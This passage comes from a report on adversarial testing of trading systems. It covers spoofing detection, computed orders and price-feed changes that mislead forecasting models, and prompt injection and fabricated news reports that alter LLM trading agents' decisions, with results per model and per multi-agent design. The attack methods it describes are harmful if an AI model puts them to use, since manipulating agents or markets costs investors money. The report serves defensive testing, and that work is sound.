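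A simple rule might raise an alert when someone cancels an order for at least 1,000 shares within a second of trading on the other side. It would catch the spoofer in the invented case but miss Mingran Wang, who used 100-share orders, waited minutes before trading and placed the two sides through different brokers. To catch him, a surveillance system could measure how far each customer's untraded orders moved the best price, then check whether a linked account traded at the new price. Neither broker could do this alone, because each saw only one side of his orders. Linking accounts might not be enough to catch learning algorithms, because two market makers in simulations by Cartea and colleagues learned to profit from each other's false orders.

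Alerts then go to analysts, who compare the suspicious sequence with the trader's usual behaviour and look for an innocent explanation. Published research gives little idea of how often real systems are wrong. The near-zero and perfect detection rates in the table above come from a simulation. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) used real orders from cryptocurrency exchanges and estimated that 31% of the large orders could have spoofed the market. This figure does not measure how many of those orders were dishonest, so it cannot be used to calculate missed cases or false alarms.

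Firms and exchanges have used machine learning for surveillance for several years, and in 2019 Nasdaq announced an AI system for detecting market abuse. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports that regulators now use AI to monitor market exposures and communications. Messages can provide evidence of intent that order data lack, but a system that searches messages would have found nothing in Mingran Wang's case until investigators had his computer. Regulators could test surveillance tools by replaying orders from proven cases among honest trading, and publish how many cases the tools find and how many honest traders they flag.

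## Testing trading models that read prices and orders

A spoofer's false bids work because both people and programs mistake them for genuine demand. An attacker can also target a price-prediction model by using it, or a surrogate model, to calculate which orders or price changes would push its forecast in the wrong direction. These orders don't have to resemble genuine demand, and a human trader might ignore them or draw the opposite conclusion from them.

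A model might summarise the order book by its size-weighted average price, which is the sum of each price multiplied by the number of shares bid or offered at it, divided by the total number of shares. With bids for 1,000 shares at £10.00 and offers of 1,000 at £10.02, the average is £10.01. If someone adds bids for another 1,000 shares at £10.00, a human would see more demand, but the average falls to £10.0067. A model that expects falls to continue would then predict a lower price.

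The attacker can also calculate where an order has most effect. Adding *q* shares at price *p* to a book of *S* shares with average *A* changes the average by

*q*(*p* − *A*)/(*S* + *q*),

so an order counts for more the further its price is from the average. If the average is £10.00, a bid at £9.91 lowers it nine times as much as a bid of the same size at £9.99, and is much less likely to trade.

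### Computed orders in a recorded book

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, attacked models that use this average. They used the first hour of each day's Nasdaq order-book data for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia from September and October 2019. For each share, they trained the models on 16 days and tested them on four. Each model received the average every hundredth of a second for one minute (6,000 values) and predicted whether the price would rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds. The three outcomes were about equally common, so a random guess would be right 33.3% of the time.

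The researchers compared a linear model, a plain neural network and an LSTM, a neural network that reads a series step by step and retains information from earlier steps. The attacker could add whole numbers of shares at the ten best buy prices and the ten best sell prices. The simulation kept each added order in every later snapshot until any trade took place at that price, then treated the whole order as filled. This rule is crude, because in reality a sale of 20 shares would go to whoever was first in the queue. But it let the researchers calculate how each order would change the model's forecast, and so use the gradient to choose which orders to add.

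The researchers measured the size of an attack in three ways: the change in the value of the attacker's cash and shares, the capital needed if every order traded, and the added shares as a percentage of the order book. The change in value averaged less than $1 before fees, partly because few orders traded and prices fell about as often as they rose. Because an average near zero can hide large individual losses, the researchers limited the capital needed to $100,000.

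| Share and model | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, random orders | Accuracy, computed orders | Average capital, computed orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | $26,808 |
| Ford, plain network | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
| Ford, LSTM | 36.4% | 35.5% | 21.8% | $10,340 |
| Nvidia, linear | 34.2% | 37.5% | 29.0% | $53,805 |
| Nvidia, plain network | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 |
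| Nvidia, LSTM | 37.1% | 35.9% | 35.6% | $5,327 |

The results for General Electric resembled those for Ford. The random orders needed more than $2 million in capital, far more than the calculated orders. The models were only slightly more accurate than guessing to begin with. On Ford, the plain network beat guessing by 3.2 percentage points, and random orders removed all of that advantage, although Goldblum and colleagues say that random orders barely impaired the models.

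Accuracy could fall to 7.2%, much worse than guessing, only because the attacker knew the right answer and could push the forecast away from it. The attacker also knew the model's parameters and saw the whole minute before choosing the first order. Goldblum and colleagues call this scenario entirely unrealistic and use it to measure how sensitive the models are.

Nvidia was harder to attack because its shares cost about $180, compared with $9 for Ford, and traded about a fifth as much. An attacker can't order a fraction of a share, so each order changed the average in larger steps and tied up more money. This protection comes from the market and the choice of input, and a firm would lose it by using the same kind of model on a cheaper, more heavily traded share.

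### Orders computed before the market opens

A more realistic attacker has to choose the orders in advance. Goldblum and colleagues therefore used many past minutes to compute one fixed schedule of orders, then applied it to new minutes. The schedule set each order's distance from the best price and was designed to produce a forecast that the attacker had picked. To test whether schedules transfer between models, they computed them on one model and tried them on others. The table shows how often a schedule succeeded on Ford data, counting only forecasts that were correct before the attack and different from the attacker's choice.

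| Model attacked | Orders computed on the linear model | Orders computed on the plain network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Plain network | 23.8% | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 31.2% | 40.5% |

The added orders made up only about 1% of the book. In one comparison, penalising large orders during the calculation cut the added orders' share of the book from 3.8% to 0.9%, while the number of successful attacks fell only from 157 to 123 out of 341.

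The LSTM did worst here, although it had resisted the direct attack best. It probably resisted that attack because its gradient was a poor guide for the attacker, as with the tree-based fraud models. However, the table has no comparison with random orders, which might also have changed some of these forecasts.

In one schedule, sell orders were followed by buy orders and then more sell orders, which made the average dip and recover. The model seems to have learned to predict that prices will return to their recent level after such a pattern. Goldblum and colleagues compare some of their computed orders to spoofing because the orders clustered at the edges of the book, where they have the most effect under the formula above.

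The simulation's biggest omission is other traders' reactions. The recorded traders act exactly as they did in 2019, although real traders respond to changes in the order book within seconds. Their responses could strengthen the false pattern or erase it before the minute is over.

### One small change to a price feed

*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who falsifies the prices that a trading program receives, without placing orders or changing prices on the exchange. This attacker might intercept the connection between the program and its broker, break into the broker's systems, or be the broker. A firm with a secure direct line to the exchange would be hard to attack this way, but smaller traders may be more exposed. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies* (Faghan, Piazza and colleagues, 2020) cites a review in which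 64% of trading applications sent login or trading data over unencrypted connections.

Nehemya and colleagues attacked three neural networks that used 25 minutes of share prices and volumes to predict whether the price would be higher or lower five minutes later. The networks were right 66% to 68% of the time on test data. Because an attacker can't know future prices, the researchers computed a single list of small changes that could be added to any 25-minute window. Their program went through 120 windows from 2 to 4 January 2018 in batches. Whenever too few windows in a batch led to a forecast of "rise", it found the smallest extra change that would correct this, added it to the list, and scaled the list down if it exceeded the size limit.

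They then tested the list on the next six weeks. The changes averaged about 0.02% of the share price, or 3.6 cents for a group of shares averaging $141. With these changes, the models forecast a rise in more than 92% of windows on average across five shares, although the price rose in only half. Random changes of the same size altered the percentage of windows with a forecast rise by no more than two points.

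In a wider test on fifteen shares, the attack reversed 40% to 44% of forecasts. The published figures imply that the models forecast a rise about half the time before the attack, so the attack turned 79% to 88% of forecast falls into forecast rises. Random changes reversed 16% to 18% of forecasts, but in both directions.

Such small changes matter because prices barely move in five minutes. If the average price was £100.00 in one five-minute period and £99.99 in the next, the model's input is a fall of 0.01%. Adding 2p to the second figure turns this into a rise of the same size.

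The attack generally weakened as the weeks passed. It did worst between 2 and 8 February 2018, when the US market dropped sharply and a list computed in a calm market could not fully hide the fall. The attack transferred very well between models. On IBM and Apple shares, a list computed for one network made the others forecast a rise 93% to 95% of the time. But the three networks had the same training data and computed the same 17 features. The result is therefore a warning to traders who use the same open-source code, but much weaker evidence about a firm that designs its own features.

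A program that forecasts every minute will use the price from 10:00 in up to 25 successive windows. If the program stores the prices it receives, an attacker can't change them later. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, point out that earlier attacks compute each window separately and so can give the same moment several contradictory values. They require one altered value for each moment and still find effective attacks on four forecasting models, though they study forecasting in general, not trading. Nehemya and colleagues sampled separate windows, so their success rates may be too high for a program that keeps its own history.

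Retraining on attacked examples gave some protection but made the model much less accurate. When these examples made up 40% of the retraining data, the attack's success rate fell from over 90% to about 70%, but the model's ordinary accuracy fell from almost 70% to slightly below 60%, which removed about half of its advantage over guessing.

### Traders trained by reward

Faghan and colleagues also altered the incoming data, but they attacked trading programs trained by reinforcement learning. One was simple and held at most one share. The other ran on TensorTrade, an open-source framework that people use for real trading. The attacker had complete knowledge of both programs.

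A single-step gradient attack changed the simple program's action in 66% of attempts. Against the TensorTrade program, it changed the type of action (buy, sell or wait) in only 6 of 242 attempts. Those changes still lowered the program's total reward, a risk-adjusted score, but the program's net worth did not always move with the reward. A tester who reports only the reward may therefore report a loss that does not appear in the owner's account.

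### Tiny orders and the format of the book

Some attacks require no calculation. Many models receive the order book as a list of the best prices that have orders, with the number of shares at each. Suppose the offers are 500 shares at £10.02, 300 at £10.05 and 400 at £10.06. An offer of one share at £10.03 takes second place in the list and moves the later offers down one place, which changes most of the model's inputs even though the market has hardly changed.

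In *Towards Robust Representations of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models*, Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues (2021) tested trading models with data on five shares traded in Helsinki. They added orders of the minimum size to the data at empty prices behind the best bid and offer, so the midpoint stayed the same. The accuracy of DeepLOB, a neural network designed for order books, fell from 77.3% to 51.4%, and that of an LSTM fell from 70.7% to 57.8%.

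They then gave each price its own fixed place in the input, including prices with no orders. In the example, the entry for £10.03 would change from 0 to 1 and no other entry would change. With this format, the LSTM scored 75.2% with or without the tiny orders. A version that added up the shares from the midpoint outwards scored 77.5% in both cases. Changing the format also improved accuracy without the tiny orders, which is unusual for a defence.

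But Wu and colleagues tested the new formats only against tiny orders placed at empty price levels. They did not test them against a computed attack like Goldblum's, which could still add larger orders at prices that affect the model's predictions.

### Who gains when a model loses

In *Adversarial trading*, Miot (2021) tested an attacker in a simulated market where a market maker adjusted its prices to the balance of buyers and sellers. The attacker couldn't see the market maker's method, so it trained a surrogate to predict the next price movement and placed small orders designed to mislead the surrogate. When the calculation required fewer shares in a queue, which the attacker couldn't arrange, it added an order on the other side of the market instead.

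The market maker's average profit fell to 67% of its normal level, and the attacker lost about 50,000 on average, in the simulation's units. Most of the money the two gave up went to the 40 ordinary investors, who each lost about 2,000 instead of 4,000. A trader placing random orders cut the market maker's profit to 71% of normal, so the attacker's calculations added little harm.

*Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (Ataiefard and Hemmati, 2023) used ABIDES, an open-source market simulator in which other traders react to orders. The attacker could see the market and each of the target's decisions, but not its code. It learned to place orders that cut the returns of three trading programs, one of them from an industrial partner, by 64% to 95%. Only 10% to 18% of the targets' losses came from trading directly with the attacker.

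The attacker lost 14% to 43% of its own portfolio. Ataiefard and Hemmati conclude that it spent less than its victims lost, but they appear to compare the percentage lost from the attacker's portfolio with the percentage cut in the victims' returns. If both sides start with £100,000 and the victim would normally earn £2,000 in a day, an 83% cut in its return costs it £1,660, while an attacker that loses 16% of its portfolio loses £16,000.

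A changed forecast can fail to pay for several reasons. The predicted gain may still be too small for the model's owner to trade. Someone else may have the order that the owner accepts, or the attacker's false orders may trade. An invented series of 1,000 attempts shows how these add up, using the same gains and losses as the earlier spoofing example:

| Event | Times it happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
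| The forecast changes | 400 | – |
| The model's owner buys 300 shares and resells them 2p lower | 250 | Owner loses £1,500 |
| The attacker supplies 100 of those shares | 100 | Attacker gains £200 |
| Someone trades with the attacker's false bids | 20 | Attacker loses £600 |

The attack has a 40% success rate and costs its victim £1,500, but the attacker loses £400. To make a profit, the attacker would have to keep the false bids from trading more than six times. An attacker with access to the data feed avoids the loss from false bids that trade, but still needs a way to trade against the victim. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) likewise distinguishes misleading an agent through text from profiting from it, which takes capital and a broker account.

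These losses don't prove that such attacks are always unprofitable. Miot's attacker was built to change forecasts, and Ataiefard and Hemmati's was rewarded for changing decisions as well as for its own wealth. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes an ABIDES simulation in which a trader rewarded only for profit discovered spoofing by itself. Some attackers, such as a market maker who wants to drive out a rival, may also accept a loss.

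### What newer studies add

The attacks in *Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025) change the slope of a 20-day share-price forecast in a chosen direction, and they doubled the slope. Luszczynski argues that simply making a forecast as wrong as possible gives an attacker no clear advantage. A neural network trained to separate altered inputs from real ones was right only 57% of the time. The attacker needs full knowledge of the model and must change the price history it reads, perhaps with malware on the victim's computer. With that much access, it would often be simpler to change the forecast or the order itself. The victim could also easily check daily closing prices against another source.

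*Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (2026) trains a trading model against a simulated opponent that worsens economic conditions, and reports higher profits and lower risk on nine exchange-traded funds. This training may help in a recession, but it doesn't test the model against someone who places orders to exploit it.

None of the order-book experiments attacked a firm's live system, and the newer studies do not settle whether Goldblum's schedules would still work in a market that reacts. There is good evidence that small changes can mislead these models, but only weak evidence that an outsider could profit from this. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026), which examines trading agents, still lists measuring attack success in dollars as an open problem.

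### A test plan

A firm should test false orders and false data separately, because they require different access. In the order test, the attacker can add orders only for whole shares at permitted prices, and can cancel only their own orders. The tester changes the order book and then recomputes the features, as with payments. An easy first test is to fill empty prices with minimum-size orders. The tester can then use a surrogate model that doesn't share the firm's features to compute a schedule of orders from past data, and run that schedule on later weeks that include a sharp market move. The tester compares the results with those from random orders that use the same capital.

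The data test should give each moment one altered value and keep that value in every later window. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) limits the number of moments the attacker can change and the size of each change, and a firm can do the same. The firm should also delay the latest prices by one step, as Faghan and colleagues did, since an attacker can do this without knowing anything about the model.

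The attacker should pay for every order that trades, including fees and the cost of reselling unwanted shares. To work out which orders trade, the tester has to estimate each order's place in the queue. The test should also limit the attacker's capital and report the worst losses as well as the average. If the exchange is likely to notice the orders, the tester can add the probability of a fine multiplied by its size to the attacker's costs.

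Replaying recorded data is a reasonable start, but it leaves out other traders' reactions. The tester should then compare simulations with and without the attacker, as in the spoofing studies, using the same random events in both. *TradeGauntlet* (2026), which tests controls on trading agents, runs its traders on matched market paths and checks the price response with ABIDES. It also replays real prices because its own simple order book is not realistic enough. *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact* (2026) adds orders that arrive in clusters and trades that move the price, both of which a simulation for market makers should include.

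The simulated reactions should match real ones where possible. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* uses cryptocurrency data to estimate how an order's size and distance from the best price change the expected price movement. It finds that orders away from the best price can also affect this movement, so a simulation whose traders respond only to the best prices would miss part of the attack's effect.

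A firm testing its own model should report, as its main result, the trading loss compared with the same run without the attacker. Changed forecasts help to explain that loss but are a poor substitute for it. The firm should identify them by comparison with the model's own forecasts before the attack, because comparing them with the true outcome mixes the attack's effect with ordinary mistakes. The firm should also report the attacker's profit, which indicates how many people would have a reason to try the attack.

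The report should also state how many trades the model made. In *TraderBench* (2026), seven of twelve AI models scored almost the same on cryptocurrency trading whether or not the testers had altered the market data. They probably followed a fixed strategy and hardly traded. A model that never trades will pass any test based on trading losses, so the firm should also report what the model earns when it is not under attack.

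## Testing trading agents that read news

On the afternoon of 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) reports that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell from 14,697 to 14,554 and then quickly recovered. The S&P 500, a broader index, briefly lost $136.5 billion in value in three minutes, according to Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* notes that the false report never appeared on the agency's own news wire, so a trader who checked the wire would have had good reason to wait.

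A trading agent can read such a report and place an order before its owner has seen either. The large banks and funds mentioned earlier do not let AI decide trades by itself, but the US broker Robinhood opened agent trading to ordinary investors in May 2026. Customers can connect assistants such as Claude or ChatGPT and either let them trade without approving each order (Wealth Professional, *AI agents can now trade your stocks*) or choose to approve trades first (Semafor, *Robinhood allows users to use AI agents to trade stocks*). Robinhood (2026) says it keeps the agent's money in a separate account, notifies the customer of every trade and lets them disconnect the agent, but does not supervise or audit the agents. Customers who do not approve trades first are notified too late to question the news behind a trade. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, cite a figure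 of more than 150,000 agent accounts at Robinhood by September 2026.

### Hidden instructions and false reports

An attacker can mislead an agent through text in two ways. One is prompt injection, in which the text contains an instruction, such as an order to ignore the agent's trading rules. The other is to publish a false report about a company. Under its rules, the agent treats news as evidence, so it can act on the report without breaking any of them, and a filter for hidden commands will find none.

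The same two researchers compared these attacks in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, published in October 2026. Their agent was about 130 lines of code built around GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model from OpenAI. It received a share's price, several technical indicators, its own position and some news, and decided whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade. The attacker could post publicly but knew nothing about the agent and had no money to trade with.

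In the main experiment, the researchers tried each of 25 pieces of false information and 20 prompt injections ten times on each of 15 US stocks. Follow-up tests brought the total to about 10,000 decisions. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's action or number of shares differed from its decision without the attack. When they repeated the unattacked decisions 150 times, none changed, so chance does not explain the results.

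| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| False report of a specific event | 79% |
| Fake panel of technical indicators | 65% |
| Same claim attributed to several sources | 62% |
| Selective evidence | 53% |
| Claim that opinion has turned | 51% |
| **All false information** | **62%** |
| **All prompt injection** | **14%** |

A quarter of the prompt injections tried to misuse tools that this agent did not have. Excluding those attempts, the prompt-injection rate is 16%. Two false reports, one about a chief executive's arrest and the other about a finance chief's resignation over inflated revenue, changed the agent's decision every time on all 15 stocks.

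But an agent that reads news is supposed to react when a chief executive is arrested. The 62% measures how strongly the agent responds to dramatic news, and it would be just as high for an agent that responded correctly to true reports. The study did not test whether the agent can tell true reports from false ones, which would require giving it true reports of the same kind and comparing its decisions.

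The large gap between the two attacks may not hold for other agents either. In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked a team of agents based on GPT-4.1 by tampering with a tenth of the items that one agent read. They counted an attack as successful only if the team made the trade the attacker wanted on a day when it would otherwise have done something else. Hidden instructions in social-media posts caused a sale in 30% of attempts and a purchase in 24%, compared with 22% and 19% for fabricated news. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that trading agents resist prompt injection, so a firm should test both attacks.

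### What makes a false report work

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, removing the named source or the urgent phrasing from the report of the arrest cut its success rate from 100% to 0%, although the claim was the same. Describing a report as unconfirmed cut success by 60% to 80%. The agent seems to have relied on the style of the report to judge whether it was true. However, the fall to 0% comes from one report about one stock, with five runs for each version.

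Wang and Saxena's other study suggests that an unsourced headline can be enough to make some models sell. They gave three newer models such a headline, about an investigation by the SEC, the US securities regulator. DeepSeek's v4-flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. Naming the SEC may itself have made the headline more convincing.

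The attacks' success also depended on what the agent was about to do. A fake indicator panel changed 91% of decisions to leave a stock alone, but only 12% of decisions to buy. For a false report of an event, the figures were 69% and 100%. The 12% is weak evidence that the agent can resist fake panels, because the published example of one recommended buying. If the agent already planned to buy the stock, such a panel would not change its decision, and the test would count the attack as a failure.

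The result for an agent that already owned shares has a similar problem. No attack changed its decision, but it sold its shares even without an attack. A false report that would make a more patient investor's agent sell could therefore look harmless in this test. A firm should test its agent with the positions it normally holds, and record which decisions each attack could have changed.

Counting any changed decision as a success can also exaggerate the attacker's control. For reports designed to cause a purchase or a sale, the researchers found that most of the changes were useful to the attacker. Of 543 changed decisions, 474 (87%) matched the attacker's aim exactly, and another 60 were planned purchases that the agent cancelled after bad news. The remaining nine went against the attacker's aim.

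The main experiment labelled the false information as adversarial, which no real attacker would do. In a further test, the researchers presented it as an ordinary headline at the start of the news. They used the 12 reports that had worked best on the original agent, with three stocks:

| Model | Labelled as adversarial | Blended into the news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
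| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

A tester who used only labelled reports would have concluded that Claude was immune. The blended reports also came first instead of last, so their position may account for some of the difference.

Adding as many as 240 other headlines did not weaken the attack on GPT-4o-mini, but those headlines were synthetic and about the wider market, and none contradicted the false report. A false report that named a different company changed only 7% of decisions, so an attacker has to write a separate report for each target, which takes little effort.

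### Larger and newer models

GPT-4o, a larger model than GPT-4o-mini, ignored fake indicator panels and claims attributed to several sources, probably because they contradicted the real indicators. False reports of events such as a sudden arrest, which nothing in its data contradicted, still changed 93% of its decisions. Overall, the five attacks in this test changed 44% of GPT-4o's decisions, compared with 65% of GPT-4o-mini's.

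Overall, the attacks changed 45% of decisions by GPT-5, which reasons at length before answering. The researchers conclude that reasoning is no defence, but the overall rate obscures GPT-5's much better resistance to false reports of events. These changed 43% of its decisions, less than half the rate for GPT-4o. Fake indicator panels changed 60%, compared with none for GPT-4o. Each panel figure comes from one prompt and five stocks, so a different result on a single stock would move it by 20 percentage points.

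The researchers chose small models because news loses its value within minutes and ordinary investors want cheap decisions. But Robinhood's customers can choose their own assistant, and Wang and Saxena report that TradingAgents, a popular open-source design, now uses GPT-6 Sol by default. The success rate for GPT-4o-mini is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for agents now in use.

Wang and Saxena tested newer models by replaying four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold every time after a fake press release from 2000 about the technology company Emulex. After the 2013 tweet, with the president's name removed, DeepSeek sold in 99% of cases and Gemini in 96%. Although GPT-5.6 Luna always sold after the press release, it almost always held its shares after the tweet and after a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon, usually explaining that the news needed confirmation.

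With Obama's name restored, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. The event was apparently in its training data. Testers who replay famous hoaxes should therefore change the details, because an attacker will write a new hoax.

### Attackers with more access

Several studies assume the attacker has more than a public account. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) altered headlines in ways a human reader would not notice, replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets or adding hidden text. They targeted language models that rated the tone of each headline for a trading program. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one day of altered headlines cut annual returns by an average of 3.67 percentage points and by as much as 17.7.

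Input validation should work well against look-alike letters and hidden text. A firm can convert the letters to standard ones and delete the hidden text before the model reads a headline, then repeat the attack to check that nothing gets through. This validation would not stop a false report written in ordinary letters.

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lets an attacker see how the agent responds and reuse the methods that worked. The attack program made small changes to Bitcoin news, such as altering a figure, a date or a cause. It also changed the agent's instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence. The attack changed 26.67% of decisions, even though 69% of the news items the agent retrieved were fake. The 26.67% is well below the 62% in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, perhaps because subtle edits give an agent less reason to trade than a reported arrest does. The two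 studies also used different agents and markets, so the comparison is rough.

Liu and colleagues found that giving the agent an analysis of past prices made it more resistant to attack. The analysis can help when a report conflicts with the market's recent behaviour, but it cannot disprove an event that supposedly happened a minute ago.

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can tamper with parts of the operator's system, including the news feed, the agent's memory and its records of past trades. One experiment replaced news and social-media posts with fabricated ones during a month of simulated trading in about 100 large US shares, but left prices unchanged. An agent that chose its own tools earned 7.8% without news, 11.6% with genuine news and 5.3% with fabricated news. An agent that followed a fixed sequence of steps earned 5.8% with fabricated news.

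The second agent never put more than 19% of its money into one share, whereas the first put in as much as 77%. Yan and colleagues conclude that fixed steps limited the damage, but their table gives no result for the second agent without an attack, so the attack's effect on that agent is unknown. The first agent also put 80% of its money into one share when it read genuine news, so the false reports did not cause this concentration risk.

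Na and colleagues also tested an attacker who could tamper with what an agent inside the team was told. When this attacker overrode the risk manager, which made the final decision, the attack succeeded in 96% of attempts to cause a sale and 99% of attempts to cause a purchase. An outsider with a social-media account could not do this. The result is a reason to protect the last agent in the chain most carefully and add a separate check after it.

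### When several agents share the decision

Many trading systems divide the work among several agents, in the hope that one will notice another's mistake. *Fake News, Real Crashes* compared three such designs, a chain, a star and a debate, with a single agent on eight stocks. In the chain, a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to a trader. In the star, three analysts with different specialities report to an aggregator, which combines their views for the trader. In the debate, three analysts exchange views twice before the trader decides.

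| Design | Attack success rate | Compared with the design's own unattacked decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | – |
| Chain | 28% | 31% |
| Star | 9% | 10% |
| Debate | 74% | 84% |

The second column of figures matters because a team that seldom trades could otherwise seem to resist attacks. That column hardly changes the result for the star. In all three designs, the false story still appeared in at least one analyst's report. The star's aggregator weighed the story against the other evidence, and the trader usually did not act on the cautious summary. In the debate, the analysts repeated the story to one another until it looked like a consensus.

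Na and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about a design similar to the star, in which one agent combines three analysts' reports and makes the decision. These are their success rates for fabricated news, with two families of model:

| Design | GPT-4.1, to cause a sale | GPT-4.1, to cause a purchase | Qwen3, to cause a sale | Qwen3, to cause a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.7% | 44.2% | 4.1% | 43.4% |
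| Analysts revise after reading each other's reports | 1.7% | 14.2% | 29.0% | 85.4% |
| Chain | 5.2% | 41.6% | 23.2% | 77.6% |
| One agent combines the reports | 5.6% | 23.6% | 16.7% | 66.7% |

The single combining agent never had the lowest rate, and on average across all three attacks it was the easiest design to mislead with either model. Letting analysts read each other's work failed in the debate, but here it gave the best protection against one attack on GPT-4.1 and the worst against both attacks on Qwen3.

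Majority voting worked only when the unaffected analysts agreed. Suppose one of three analysts reads a false report and votes to buy. If the other two vote to hold, the attack fails, but if either would already vote to buy, the false report can create a majority for buying. With GPT-4.1, at least one unaffected analyst already voted to buy on 45% of the days when an attack could cause a purchase. When the attacker misled two analysts, the attack's success rate rose from 44% to 69%.

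The similarly named designs differ in two ways that could explain the studies' disagreement. The star has a separate trader after the aggregator, while the combining agent in Na and colleagues' design makes the final decision. Na and colleagues tampered with only one analyst's information, whereas the star's analysts all read the same feed. Neither study supports choosing a design by its name, so a firm needs to test its own arrangement with its own model, using attacks in both directions.

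It is also unclear whether the star would act on true news. Without an attack, it traded only one of the eight stocks, and the test included no genuine reports of arrests or resignations. A team that doubted every surprising report would do equally well in this test but would trade poorly on real news.

### Changed decisions and lost money

An attack can control an agent's trades without costing the owner money. *Fake News, Real Crashes* tested an agent on two months of past prices for six stocks, with $10,000 of the account's own money and $10,000 of borrowed money. A single false report made the agent place orders worth about $16,000. Repeated good news left the account an average of $1,309 better off than without the attack, because most of the shares rose. Repeated bad news cost it $309. The good-news campaign also increased the largest fall in the account's value by an average of 7.9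 percentage points, so the owner took a risk they had not chosen.

Similarly, Na and colleagues found that overriding the risk manager changed 97% of decisions but reduced the final value of a $100,000 portfolio by an average of only $43 per attempt. The typical successful attack did not change the portfolio at all. For example, an order to sell has no effect if the portfolio holds no shares.

A sustained attack did more harm. Over three months, the GPT-4.1 team that voted beat buying and holding the same shares by 12.3 percentage points without fabricated news, but by only 0.3 points with it. The advantage of the team with a single combining agent fell less, from 5.4 points to 1.4.

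### Judging a filter on real news

A filter that blocked all news would reduce the success rate of false reports to zero, but the agent would then have nothing to read. Anyone comparing filters needs to know how much genuine news each one blocks. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 genuine urgent reports and 20 false ones in a year:

| Filter | False reports blocked | Genuine reports blocked |
|---|---|---|
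| A, strict setting | 18 | 300 |
| A, relaxed setting | 4 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 20 |

Testers can compare defences fairly by first fixing the false-alarm rate at a level the firm can accept, and then measuring how many attacks still succeed. At its strict setting, defence A stops more attacks than defence B, but the agent misses 30% of the genuine reports. When both defences have a false-alarm rate of 2%, B stops more than twice as many false reports as A.

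The genuine reports in the test must resemble the false ones. Routine market commentary is easy to let through, so a filter could have almost no false alarms on an ordinary day and still block every true report of an arrest. *Fake News, Real Crashes* recommends measuring attack success at a fixed false-alarm rate on realistic news, but its claim that the star has almost no false alarms is based only on ordinary news. It also suggests that a filter that halved attack success while blocking up to 5% of real news would improve on the star, although the star does better on both measures by the paper's own figures.

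### Checking the source

A filter that reads only the wording is unlikely to stop a well-written false report without also blocking true ones. A true report of an arrest and a false one can contain exactly the same words, including the named source and urgent phrasing that made the agent believe the false one. Telling them apart requires checking where the report came from and whether anyone else can confirm it.

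Wang and Saxena point out that the four hoaxes they discuss came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service, so checking the source's label would probably not have caught any of them. A better check is to look for the same claim in a place the attacker is less likely to control. For the 2013 tweet, that was the Associated Press's news wire. For a claim about a company's financial accounts or executives, it could be a filing with the regulator.

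A second report helps confirm a claim only if it is independent. Two websites that copy the same post provide no more evidence than the post itself. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, claims attributed to several sources in one feed changed 62% of decisions. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found none that both recorded where its news came from and required confirmation from another source. Seven described no protection against manipulated news.

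An agent that always waits for confirmation will trade later than its competitors, because the first true report of an event is also unconfirmed. The firm could let the agent make a small trade on an unconfirmed report and require stronger evidence for a larger one, in addition to the order limits and kill switches discussed in the next section. Confirmation matters more when many agents read the same feed, since one false report could make them all trade at once.

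The firm should also record each item's source and arrival time, as Ren and colleagues recommend. If a trade goes wrong, an investigator can compare the item with the publisher's feed and find later decisions that relied on it. The agent's explanation is less useful for this because it may not reflect why the agent traded.

To test an agent's source check, a firm can present one invented event in several ways: from an unknown account, from a trusted account that has supposedly been hacked, and from two outlets that copied the same post. The agent should not make a large trade on any of these versions. The firm should then replay true reports of similar events, keeping the original delay between each first report and its confirmation, to measure how much profit the agent gives up by waiting.

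## Limiting the damage when a trading model is misled

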